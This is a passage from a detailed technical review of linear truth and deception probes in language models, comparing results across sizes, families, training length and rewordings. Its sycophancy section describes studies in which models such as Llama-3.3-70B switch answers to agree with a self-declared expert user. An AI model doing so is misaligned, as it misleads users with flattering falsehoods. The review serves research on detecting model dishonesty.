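| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Parameter count is a poor basis for comparing models from different families. Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, succeeded on as many topics as the larger Llama-2-13B from 2023. Across the Llama models, the number of topics never falls as parameter count rises, but most of the gain comes between the 7B and 8B models, which Meta trained with different recipes. The almost ninefold increase in size from 8B to 70B adds only one or two topics. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, is about as large as Llama-2-7B and succeeded on four topics, although its result on general facts was marginal.

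### What the 0.5 threshold hides

An AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99, and a rise from 0.05 to 0.45 doesn't count at all. The earlier algebra for half-abstract concepts shows why this matters. If a probe gives truth weight a and association weight b, its scores are proportional to a + b on affirmative statements and to a − b on negated ones. AUROC on negated statements is therefore above 0.5 whenever a is even slightly larger than b.

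Suppose a probe separates affirmative statements almost perfectly, with d′ = 6. If the noise is the same for negated statements, their d′ is 6(a − b)/(a + b):

| Truth's share of the score, a/(a + b) | d′ on negated statements | AUROC | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.4 | 0.04 | no |
| 45% | −0.6 | 0.34 | no |
| 55% | 0.6 | 0.66 | yes |
| 70% | 2.4 | 0.96 | yes |
| 100% | 6.0 | 1.00 | yes |

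A shift from 45% to 55% turns a failure into a success, while the much larger shift from 55% to 100% does not change the count. If several topics have a similar balance, the smaller shift could move a model from zero successes to four. The tie between Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B could therefore hide a large difference, and the gap between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B could reflect a small one.

A stricter threshold would leave Llama-2-7B last or tied for last, because it can only remove successes, but it could change the order of the other models. Bao and colleagues also report that the scores themselves tend to be higher in more capable models, both for negation and for statements joined by "and" or "or".

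The zero for Llama-2-7B may partly reflect the choice of layer. For each model, they chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Llama-3.1-8B had a clear best layer, but in Llama-2-7B this separation peaked only for Spanish translations. Another layer of Llama-2-7B might have given a better result, since the inverted transfer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* disappeared a few layers later in the same model.

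### Parameters, training or capability?

Size and architecture alone produce no truth encoding. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same four probes on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Differences between families of the same size must therefore come largely from training, which varies between families in several ways at once.

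Model families of similar size can differ in how much data they were trained on. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and every size of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of training. The comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its quality, because Meta also changed its data sources and filters.

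The number of training tokens cannot be the whole explanation either. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B were trained on the same amount of text, yet one succeeded on no topics and the other on four. Tokens per parameter explain the results no better, since Llama-2-7B had about 290 and Llama-3.1-70B only about 210. Training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, puts the models in a plausible order. Compared with Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B used about 1.9 times as much compute, Llama-3.1-8B 8.6 times and Llama-3.1-70B 75 times. But with four models and a topic count from zero to six, many other measures would fit too.

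Bao and colleagues favour general capability, as measured by standard benchmarks, as the explanation for these differences. Mistral-7B provides a small test. Its benchmark results lie between those of Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B, and its probes performed about as well as theirs. If parameter count were the explanation, its probes should have performed more like Llama-2-7B's.

Capability is therefore the better predictor here, but it results from size, data and training length, so it isn't a cause in the way they might be. Many benchmark questions, like the transfer test, require factual knowledge and an understanding of words like "not". The correlation doesn't show which part of training improved both benchmark scores and transfer.

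Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat or instruct model, made little difference to these counts. Three of the four Llama pairs had the same count before and after, and the fourth differed by one topic. Post-training may matter more for other kinds of statement. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, it moves the direction for sycophantic lying further from the directions for other types of truth.

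### Comparisons with Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

In an earlier comparison, a 7B model from one family outperformed a 7B model from another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether one linear probe could work across very different tasks. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA reached 82% accuracy on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, which cover question answering, summarisation and sentence completion. Training on 41 datasets from 14 other kinds of task raised the average on those eight to 69%.

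The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test datasets for three models.

| Model | Mass-mean | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 70.5% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 73.9% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 77.1% | 72.2% |

Mistral-7B beats LLaMA-2-7B-chat with either probe, but it beats LLaMA-2-13B-chat only with the mass-mean probe. Half of its lead over the 13B model comes from one summarisation dataset, XSum. When the models were asked directly whether an answer was correct, the 13B chat model did better, scoring 72.7% to Mistral's 59.1%. Mistral was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so its answers were a poor measure of what a probe could read from its activations. Benchmarks that rely on a model's answers could underrate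 other base models in the same way.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues held size fixed and trained LLaMA-2-7B-chat to judge correctness on the data they had used for the probes. They then applied the original probes to the new model without retraining them. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points for the mass-mean probe and 5.9 for logistic regression. Moving to the 13B model and training new probes had added about 3.4 points. So training can improve truth encoding more than moving to a model nearly twice the size. But this training taught the model the distinction that the probes detect, which ordinary training does not do directly.

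Newer comparisons suggest that model families differ less in how linearly they encode truth than in how well that encoding generalizes across kinds of statements. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Within each dataset, linear probes did about as well as small neural networks in all three models, and the probes were at least 80% accurate on every natural-language dataset. Linear probes therefore seem to work in all three similarly sized models when the training and test statements are of one kind, although their accuracies could still differ considerably above 80%.

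The families also seem to organise truth in a similar way. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and another when they are negated, and that the two directions span a plane. The same structure appeared in Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. One axis of such a plane can carry truth and the other a signal that flips with polarity, as association does in the algebra above. On this interpretation, families share both signals but differ in their relative strength. Bao and colleagues argue that in more capable models the direction learned from affirmative statements moves closer to the general truth direction.

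Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, compared Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 by changing activations instead of classifying them. They searched for directions whose removal makes a model answer simple factual questions wrongly. Removing a single direction flipped at least 98.6% of answers in all five models, from 2B to 14B, so this test showed no clear difference between the families. They then looked for sets of two to five perpendicular directions and tested random mixtures of the directions in each set. The average share of flipped answers stayed above 91% for Qwen 7B and 14B and for Gemma 9B.

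Results for the two smallest models were less regular. With two directions, 100% of answers flipped for Gemma 2B but only 45% for Qwen 3B. With five, 27% flipped for Gemma and 65% for Qwen. Which small model looks better therefore depends on how many directions the search uses. The search also optimises the directions to flip answers, so they may not be the directions that separate true statements from false ones.

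### How a one-layer model comes to encode truth

These comparisons don't explain why training would produce a truth encoding at all. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that training might do so because tracking truth helps predict text in which true statements cluster together, as do false ones. For example, text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely to continue with other false claims.

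In their toy data, each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and now has to predict the last token, choosing among a large number A of possible attributes:

- If it ignores whether the first pair was true, it should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each other one about (1 − ρ)/A. Its average error is −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/A).
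- If it tracks whether the first pair was true, it can be certain after a true pair and spread its guess evenly after a false one. Its average error is (1 − ρ) log A.

The difference is −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. With logarithms to base 2, tracking truth saves 1 bit per text when half the texts are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

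The model tracks whether a statement is true by comparing the attribute it has stored for a subject with the attribute given in the text. Its single layer averages contributions from the tokens so far and adds the result to the current activation. After training, the token "France" contributes its stored attribute minus itself, or Paris − France. The token "Paris" contributes France − Paris, so the two contributions cancel after "France, Paris". The token "Rome" contributes Italy − Rome, so all four terms remain after "France, Rome".

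A false pair therefore leaves a longer activation than a true one. The layer then divides each activation by its own length, a standard step called normalisation, which lets a linear probe detect the difference. If all the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the activation at the second token always contains the token itself and a marker for its position, which together have a squared length of 2. A true pair adds nothing to this, while the averaged leftovers of a false pair add 1. Dividing by the length shrinks the position marker to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 after a false one. A probe that reads only the marker can separate the two with a cut-off of 0.65.

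Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones. "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" together contain the same tokens as "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so any weighted sum gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false ones. It therefore can't put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false ones below it.

Memorisation comes first because the model must be able to recall "Paris" for "France" before it can compare "Paris" with "Rome". In a one-layer model with all parameters trainable, trained on 99% true texts, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 batches, and the truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500. A higher share of true texts delayed the encoding further. It still emerged at 99.9% true texts but not at 100%.

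### Does the mechanism explain real model families?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same order of events in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. The research group EleutherAI has released copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint a series of statements, either all true or all false, followed by a factual statement to complete. They then trained a linear probe to classify whether the earlier statements were true or false.

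| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Every row has the same number of parameters, so the whole rise comes from training. This is stronger evidence that training length matters than any comparison between finished families, because the architecture and data source also stay the same. Knowledge and truth encoding grew together for most of the run rather than in two clean phases, perhaps because the training data kept introducing new facts. In Pythia, the signal built up gradually over many layers instead of being created by normalisation. The toy model may therefore be right about why training favours truth encoding but wrong about the mechanism that produces it.

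The evidence for the incentive in natural text is also thin. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same news article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels describe whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an article that accurately reports that a strike did not take place would have an event labelled "certainly false" without making a false statement. Better support comes from Llama-3-8B, which assigned a correct answer about 4.5 times lower probability after two false statements than after two true ones.

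If the mechanism operates in large models, size and training length should partly substitute for each other, since both help a model memorise the facts it needs for the comparison. That would fit the tie between a 13B model trained on 2 trillion tokens and an 8B model trained on 15 trillion.

Less intuitively, it predicts that filtering out falsehoods should delay truth encoding, because filtering brings ρ closer to 1. Developers of newer families tend to filter more strictly and train for longer, and these two changes would have opposite effects. The distribution of falsehoods should matter too. If they were scattered evenly across documents instead of clustered, one false statement would not help a model predict whether the next was false, so tracking truth would bring no benefit.

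The mechanism also leaves out how models handle negation, which is where Bao and colleagues found that families differ. The toy model detects whether a subject and an attribute match. This is the association signal from the earlier algebra, which misleads probes on negated statements such as "Paris is not in France". To judge such statements correctly, a model has to combine the match with the word "not", and the toy data don't train it to do this.

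No published study appears to have tested these predictions across families. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same facts and the same number of tokens, varying only the amount of false text and how strongly it clusters. Training length is easier to study because some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with OLMo, publish both their data and their intermediate checkpoints. Running the negation test on those checkpoints would show whether models separate true from false affirmative statements before that separation transfers to negated ones. If so, Llama-2-7B may have failed the test partly because its training was too short for its size.

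## For which kinds of statement does scale not help?

Most comparisons so far use plain factual statements, and other kinds of statement respond differently to size. Number comparisons improve only at larger sizes. A probe trained on "larger than" statements gets "smaller than" statements backwards at 13B but not at 70B. One test of negation shows a reversal at 70B. For counting, multi-step arithmetic and sycophantic answers, published scores show little or no gain from size, although there are few comparisons. The best-known reversal involves common misconceptions, but it was measured in models' outputs, which are weak evidence about their activations.

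### Number comparisons

In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separate along one direction, and "smaller than" statements separate along the opposite one. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features that work like truth and association in the earlier algebra. The first correlates with truth in both datasets, while the second correlates with truth positively in one dataset and negatively in the other.

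They don't name the second feature for numbers, but a natural candidate is order, meaning whether the larger number comes first. It does in both "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four", but only the first statement is true.

Let u be the direction of the truth feature and v the direction of the order feature, and assume that they are perpendicular and have length 1. Let α be the distance between the means of true and false statements along u, and β the same distance along v. In "larger than" statements the two features agree, so the mass-mean direction is αu + βv. In "smaller than" statements they disagree, so it is αu − βv. The cosine of the angle between these two directions is

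(α² − β²) / (α² + β²).

If β is three times α, the cosine is −0.8 and the two directions are nearly opposite, as at 13B. If α is three times β, the cosine is +0.8 and they nearly coincide. If α and β are equal, the directions are perpendicular, which is roughly what Marks and Tegmark saw for cities and negated cities in one layer of the 13B model. The directions can therefore change from nearly opposite to nearly the same without the model learning a new feature, as long as truth becomes stronger relative to order.

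A mass-mean probe amplifies whichever feature is stronger. When a probe trained on "larger than" statements scores "smaller than" statements, the mean score of true statements minus that of false ones is α² − β², where α is the strength of the truth feature and β is the strength of the order feature. If order is twice as strong as truth, it outweighs truth four to one.

Garg lists the published accuracies, and they fit this account. Mass-mean probes trained on "larger than" statements classified 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly at 13B and 55% at 70B. Garg's text-only classifier got 0%, because a statement that begins with a high number is usually true in the "larger than" dataset and false in the "smaller than" dataset. The 13B probe therefore did little better than the text-only classifier.

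At 70B, the probe no longer gets the answers backwards, but its 55% accuracy is barely better than guessing. The plot for the 70B model suggests closer agreement between the two datasets than this accuracy does, but it shows only the two directions in which activations vary most. The probe uses all directions, including weaker ones that may still track order.

Training on both kinds of comparison cancels the order feature, just as adding negated statements cancels association. Probes trained this way already did well on Spanish translations at 13B, so the model had a signal shared by number comparisons and translations. Greater size seems mainly to have made this signal more prominent relative to the order feature.

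### Negation

On one test of negation, the larger model did worse, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis of growing abstraction predicts. According to figures Garg lists, mass-mean probes trained on affirmative city statements classified 75% of negated ones correctly at 13B but only 37% at 70B. Here, the second feature in the two-feature account is the close association of city and country instead of number order. On that account, truth outweighed this association at 13B, but the reverse was true at 70B.

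The design of the test could explain part of the fall. Every city–country pair in the negated dataset also occurs in the affirmative one with the opposite label, so a probe that has partly memorised the pairs will tend to misclassify the negated statements. Garg's text-only classifier scored 35% for this reason, close to the 70B probe's 37%. Training on some cities and testing on negated statements about others would remove the problem.

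The choice of layer may also matter. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for cities and negated cities are opposite in early layers, then become perpendicular, and finally align. Marks and Tegmark used one layer per model for these tests, and the layer they chose at 70B may come earlier in this sequence than the one at 13B.

Newer models of the same size don't show the reversal. In Bao and colleagues' negation test, transfer succeeded on more topics in Llama-3.1-70B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

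Marks and Tegmark also report an anomaly at 70B that they could not explain. Mass-mean probes trained on statements about cities together with their negations performed poorly, while those trained on both kinds of number comparison performed well. Association is an unlikely cause, because training on opposites should cancel it.

The problem affects only some kinds of statement. The same probes did very well on negated Spanish translations at 70B, and shifting activations along the probes' direction still changed the model's labels for plain translations. The poor results probably come from other test sets, such as number comparisons, compound statements or the three rougher datasets from earlier work.

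One possible cause is interference from other features. Marks and Tegmark omit the covariance correction when they test a mass-mean probe on a new kind of statement. As a result, features that vary a lot across those statements for reasons unrelated to truth, such as sentence structure, can add enough noise to the probe's scores to obscure the truth signal.

To test this explanation, one could measure separation (d′) on each test set, with and without a covariance correction fitted to that set. Whatever the result, the anomaly doesn't show that the 70B model lost truth information, because probes trained on number comparisons worked well on the same model.

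### Counting and multi-step arithmetic

Some statements are hard to judge as true or false because a model must first work out an answer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks that require progressively more steps. Six use the same facts about which country a city is in, so the harder of these need more steps but no extra knowledge.

The last column of the table gives the share of variation in the activations that lies along the probe's truth direction at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

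| Task | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
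| Double counting, six cities | A list with 2 cities in Germany and 1 in Greece | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same task, AUROC was close to 1 for the first four tasks but only 0.82 for counting over five cities. Most of this drop came between two and three cities. A model may not need to count with two cities, because it can check whether both are in the country, but this shortcut doesn't work with three or more.

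Transfer to the harder task was much worse. A probe trained on two-city counting reached only 0.57 on five-city counting. Its separation (d′) was about 0.25, a fifth of the roughly 1.3 for a probe trained on five-city counting.

Arithmetic shows the same pattern. A probe trained on sums with one operation did worse on two operations and worse still on three. Training on two operations still left AUROC on three below 0.65. Yet the probe trained on one operation averaged 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks, so changing the topic from sums to cities hurt transfer less than adding two operations did.

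The truth direction's low share of the variation on harder tasks may contribute to the failures, because other features can more easily mask a weak truth signal. But truth can still be readable when that share is small. At layer 25, true and false sums with one operation still separated, although their truth direction carried only 1% of the variation.

Poulis and colleagues found that transfer to harder counting tasks stayed low in all four models they tested (Gemma-2 at 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B). They tested nothing larger than 9B, so transfer may stay low in larger models or may improve.

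Truth encoding for statements about counts might still improve at larger scales. A model can encode whether a count is right only if it has worked out the count by the time it processes the end of the sentence. It has a fixed number of layers in which to do this, and larger models usually have more. If a small model never works out the count, a probe can't detect from its activations whether the stated count is right.

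Poulis and colleagues argue that a lack of ability can't explain the failed transfer, because a score of 0.82 shows that truth is readable for five-city lists. However, a model that gets easy lists right and hard ones wrong could produce the same score. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, which would help distinguish poor counting from poor encoding. The harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

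### Sycophantic and expectation-inverted falsehoods

Truth probes can also fail when a prompt pushes a model towards falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested this with two datasets.

To build the sycophancy dataset, Ying and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked the same questions with a biography in which the user claimed to be an expert and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled its new answer a lie. They paired each lie with an honest answer to the same question, using the same biography except that the user favoured the model's original answer.

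Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was more confident. Some original answers were wrong, so a switch could be a correction. But the results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

The expectation-inverted dataset uses ordinary true and false statements, preceded by an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues label it a lie. They label a false statement honest because it is what the user asked for.

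Probes trained on the other five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The two failures mean different things because the labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are the opposite of literal truth. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score 0 on that dataset, and one that perfectly tracked whether the model was following the instruction would score 1, so these probes tracked neither well. The instruction seems to have changed the activations enough that a direction learned from plain statements no longer worked.

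The probe trained on all the datasets together could have succeeded even if the model has no single truth feature. Suppose truth lies along a direction u in factual statements and along a perpendicular direction v in sycophantic answers. A probe that uses u + v could work on both if activations vary little along v in factual statements and along u in sycophantic answers.

An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with this possibility. Ying and colleagues shifted the model's activations along different truth directions while it processed factual questions. They then subtracted the log-probability the model gave a wrong answer from the log-probability it gave the right one. Directions specific to one dataset increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they suggest that a direction that is good for detecting falsehoods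 may not be one the model uses to answer questions.

Ying and colleagues also found that the geometry of two probes predicts how well one will transfer to the other's dataset. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, they computed

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so a strong relationship is to be expected. If one probe classifies a dataset well and another ranks its statements almost identically, the second must classify them well too. The result is still useful because it shows that two directions can look almost perpendicular and yet work equally well. Definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine near zero, but a probe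 trained on the first reached 0.99 on the second.

Post-training affected transfer to sycophancy more than size did. The table gives the AUROC on sycophantic lies for probes trained on the other types of truth, except ethical statements.

| Llama version | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Chat | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Increasing model size from 8B to 70B did not change the score in the base versions and raised it by 0.03 in the chat versions. Post-training reduced the score by 0.15 at 8B and 0.12 at 70B. These probes used a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment, which may be why the 70B chat model scored 0.62 here instead of about 0.55. The conclusion about post-training also depends on the penalty, because in the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models, post-training reduced the alignment between sycophancy and the other types of truth only when the penalty was strong.

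Another weakness of the comparison by size is that the 8B and 70B probes have different test sets, because each model supplies its own sycophantic answers. If the larger model switches its answers mainly on harder questions, for example, its lies may be harder to detect, which could hide an improvement in the encoding.

### Common misconceptions

In 2022, larger models scored worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Larger models are better at predicting human text, including the misconceptions in it, so their answers can be less true. Later work found that this kind of trend can reverse at still larger sizes.

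Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, examined 63 base models from 16 families to find where TruthfulQA scores stop falling with model size and start rising. For neighbouring sizes within a family, Amin divided the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. A negative value usually means that the larger model did better on HellaSwag but worse on TruthfulQA. Amin reports negative values at small sizes and positive values at large sizes in 14 of the 16 families.

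The size at which the sign changes differs almost 60-fold between families:

| Family | Models | Size at which the trend changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12B |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3B |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3B |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7B |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5B |
| Falcon | 3 | 7B |
| Phi | 4 | no change; positive throughout |
| Qwen3 | 5 | no change; positive throughout |

Amin attributes the positive trends in Phi and Qwen3 to carefully selected training data. A 1.5B model from the older Qwen2.5 family showed a dip on a related internal measure, while a Qwen3 model of similar size did not. But Alibaba also changed other parts of the training between the two generations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

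The turning points are rough estimates. Falcon has only three models, so there are only two changes to compare. For Pythia, the 95% interval for the turning point runs from 2.9B to 13.4B, past the family's largest model at 12B. The correlation between the two benchmarks across all eight Pythia models is −0.989, which makes a clear recovery among the largest models unlikely. The Pythia scores therefore fit a decline over the whole range about as well as a decline followed by a turn.

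More importantly, these scores are based on the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, so they do not establish a reversal in activations. A larger model could give a popular misconception a higher probability while its activations still mark the claim as false. A probe might miss this if it was trained only on plain facts, where "commonly repeated" and "true" nearly always agree. The two differ for misconceptions, which are commonly repeated but false, just as truth and order differ in "smaller than" statements.

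Amin also measured the models' activations, but these measurements do not test truth encoding. One compares the average activation for reasoning prompts with the average for truthfulness prompts, and the two can be similar whether or not a model separates true statements from false ones. In another experiment, Amin added a truth direction to the activations of three Pythia models. This changed the output for 60% of prompts at 410M, 30% at 1B and 20% at 2.8B. Amin interprets the decline as a sign that larger models needed less correction, but another possible explanation is that the same shift had less influence on them.

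Evidence from internal signals is sparse. TruthV's accuracy on TruthfulQA barely changed between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which suggests no gain over this narrow range but isn't a reversal. To find a reversal in activations, researchers would have to test probes on the same true statements and misconceptions at every size of a model family whose TruthfulQA scores fall as the models get larger, such as Pythia.

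## Do truth probes on larger models break more easily under rewording?

Two studies report that probes on larger models break more easily under rewording, and these are the clearest reversals on record. In Meta's Llama models, truth probes lost accuracy fastest at 70B as the statements became less like ordinary text. In Google's Gemma 3 models, deception probes trained on neutral text reportedly did worse at 27B than at 4B when the writing style changed. Neither result establishes that larger models encode truth less robustly. The Llama result depends on a single model and on a slope with unclear units, and the Gemma result largely disappears when the training text is more varied.

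### Fixed and retrained probes

The two studies use probes differently. A fixed probe is trained on the original statements and tested on reworded ones. A retrained probe is trained on reworded statements and tested on other statements reworded in the same way.

Suppose true statements have activations near (1, 0) and false ones near (−1, 0), so a probe learns to classify statements by the first coordinate. Without retraining, this probe drops to chance if rewording moves the two groups to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and it gets every answer wrong if rewording swaps the groups. A retrained probe would be perfect in both cases and would fail only if the two groups overlapped after rewording.

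A fixed probe may fail because its direction is wrong for the new text, but if a retrained probe also fails, the information has probably become harder to read. It may still be there, because the probe could have been trained on too few examples or on the wrong layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that fixed probes trained on affirmative statements got negated ones backwards in early layers. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on negated statements, and the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. They conclude that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes, not from the model's activations.

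### Truth probes on altered statements

Haller and colleagues tested ten models from four families. They altered statements in five ways:

- one to five typing errors at random positions
- stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters
- inverted word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- negation
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, and used perplexity to measure how unusual a version was for a model. For a text of N tokens u₁ … u_N, perplexity is

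PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) ).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts the text better has a lower perplexity. For each model, Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the AUROC of all versions against their average perplexity. A steeper downward slope means that AUROC falls faster as the text becomes more unusual.

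The table gives the slopes for Llama on the True-False dataset. The first two columns show the activation probes, and P(True) is the method of asking the model whether a statement is correct.

| Size | Small neural network | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

With the neural network, the 70B model had the steepest slope of all ten models and Gemma-3-4B had the flattest, at −0.07. P(True) became somewhat more robust between 3B and 70B. The 70B model also had the steepest slopes for both activation probes on MMLU, OpenBookQA (science questions) and TruthfulQA, the other three datasets.

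Missing knowledge doesn't seem to cause the decline. Haller and colleagues checked this only for the 8B model, by keeping just the MMLU questions it had answered correctly. The neural network's slope was −0.67 on those questions, compared with −0.53 on all questions.

Perplexity doesn't fully explain the drop in AUROC under rewording either. At 8B, translating the statements lowered AUROC even though the translations had no higher perplexity than the originals.

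### What the slope measures

Haller and colleagues call their measure a standardised slope but don't say how they standardised it. The usual method divides both variables by their standard deviations. If b is the ordinary slope, s_P the standard deviation of perplexity and s_A that of AUROC, the standardised slope is

b · s_P / s_A = r,

where r is the correlation between perplexity and AUROC. A correlation can't go below −1, so −1.53 is impossible under this definition, as is the −5.30 reported for the 70B model on MMLU.

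The published standard errors make it possible to estimate what full standardisation would give. Dividing a slope by its standard error gives a ratio t that doesn't depend on the units, and with n versions of the dataset,

r = t / √(t² + n − 2).

The degrees of freedom of another correlation in the paper imply 12 versions of True-False. If the errors are ordinary regression errors, the neural network's fully standardised slopes would be about −0.97 at 1B, −0.87 at 3B, −0.89 at 8B and −0.82 at 70B. The 70B model would then have the flattest slope of the four, but that wouldn't make it the most robust, because these slopes are correlations, which measure how closely the scores follow a line, not how far they fall.

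The published numbers make most sense as percentage points of AUROC lost per unit of perplexity. The results by MMLU topic for the 8B model support this reading. If the slope is in these units, multiplying it by a topic's original perplexity gives the points lost when perplexity doubles:

| MMLU topic | Original perplexity | Slope | Points lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 5.0 | −2.25 | 11.2 |
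| High school US history | 6.3 | −1.80 | 11.4 |
| Anatomy | 10.1 | −1.01 | 10.2 |
| World religions | 15.8 | −0.70 | 11.1 |
| Business ethics | 17.1 | −0.65 | 11.1 |

The slopes differ more than threefold, but the points lost are almost the same. In 23 of the 28 topics with an original AUROC of at least 0.75, the loss is between 8 and 12.5 points. Exceptions include high school European history, at 17 points, and human aging, at 6. Much of the difference in slope seems to come from the topics' original perplexity, although Haller and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models learn some topics more robustly than others.

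The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose that typing errors lower AUROC by 20 points in two models. If perplexity rises from 20 to 60 in the smaller model, its slope is −0.5. If the larger model predicts all text better and its perplexity rises only from 10 to 30, its slope is −1, although both probes lost the same amount. Standardising with one pair of standard deviations for all models would allow slopes below −1 but would not fix this problem. Only standardising perplexity separately for each model would fix it, and the topic results suggest that this didn't happen.

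The perplexity range may also explain why Gemma-3-4B looks so robust. Its slope on True-False was almost as flat for P(True) (−0.08) as for the neural network (−0.07). Both methods use the same perplexities, so an unusually wide range would flatten both slopes. The linear probe's results on Gemma 3 are also suspicious, because at 4B its slope was 0.00 with an error of 0.00 on all four datasets. This suggests that the probe never learned to separate the statements and gave every text the same score.

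### Comparing the probes with the model's answers

A narrower perplexity range can't easily explain the whole reversal at 70B. For each model, the probes and P(True) share the same perplexity values, so dividing one slope by the other cancels the units. The table shows the neural network probe's slope divided by P(True)'s. A ratio above 1 means the probe's AUROC fell faster than P(True)'s.

| Dataset | 3B | 8B | 70B |
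|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.8 |

The ratio jumps at 70B on every dataset, for the linear probe as well. On True-False, P(True)'s slope became flatter, but it would have become about 3.6 times as steep if a narrower range alone had caused the probe's steeper slope. The range could fully explain the probe's steeper slope only if P(True) had also become about six times as robust between 8B and 70B.

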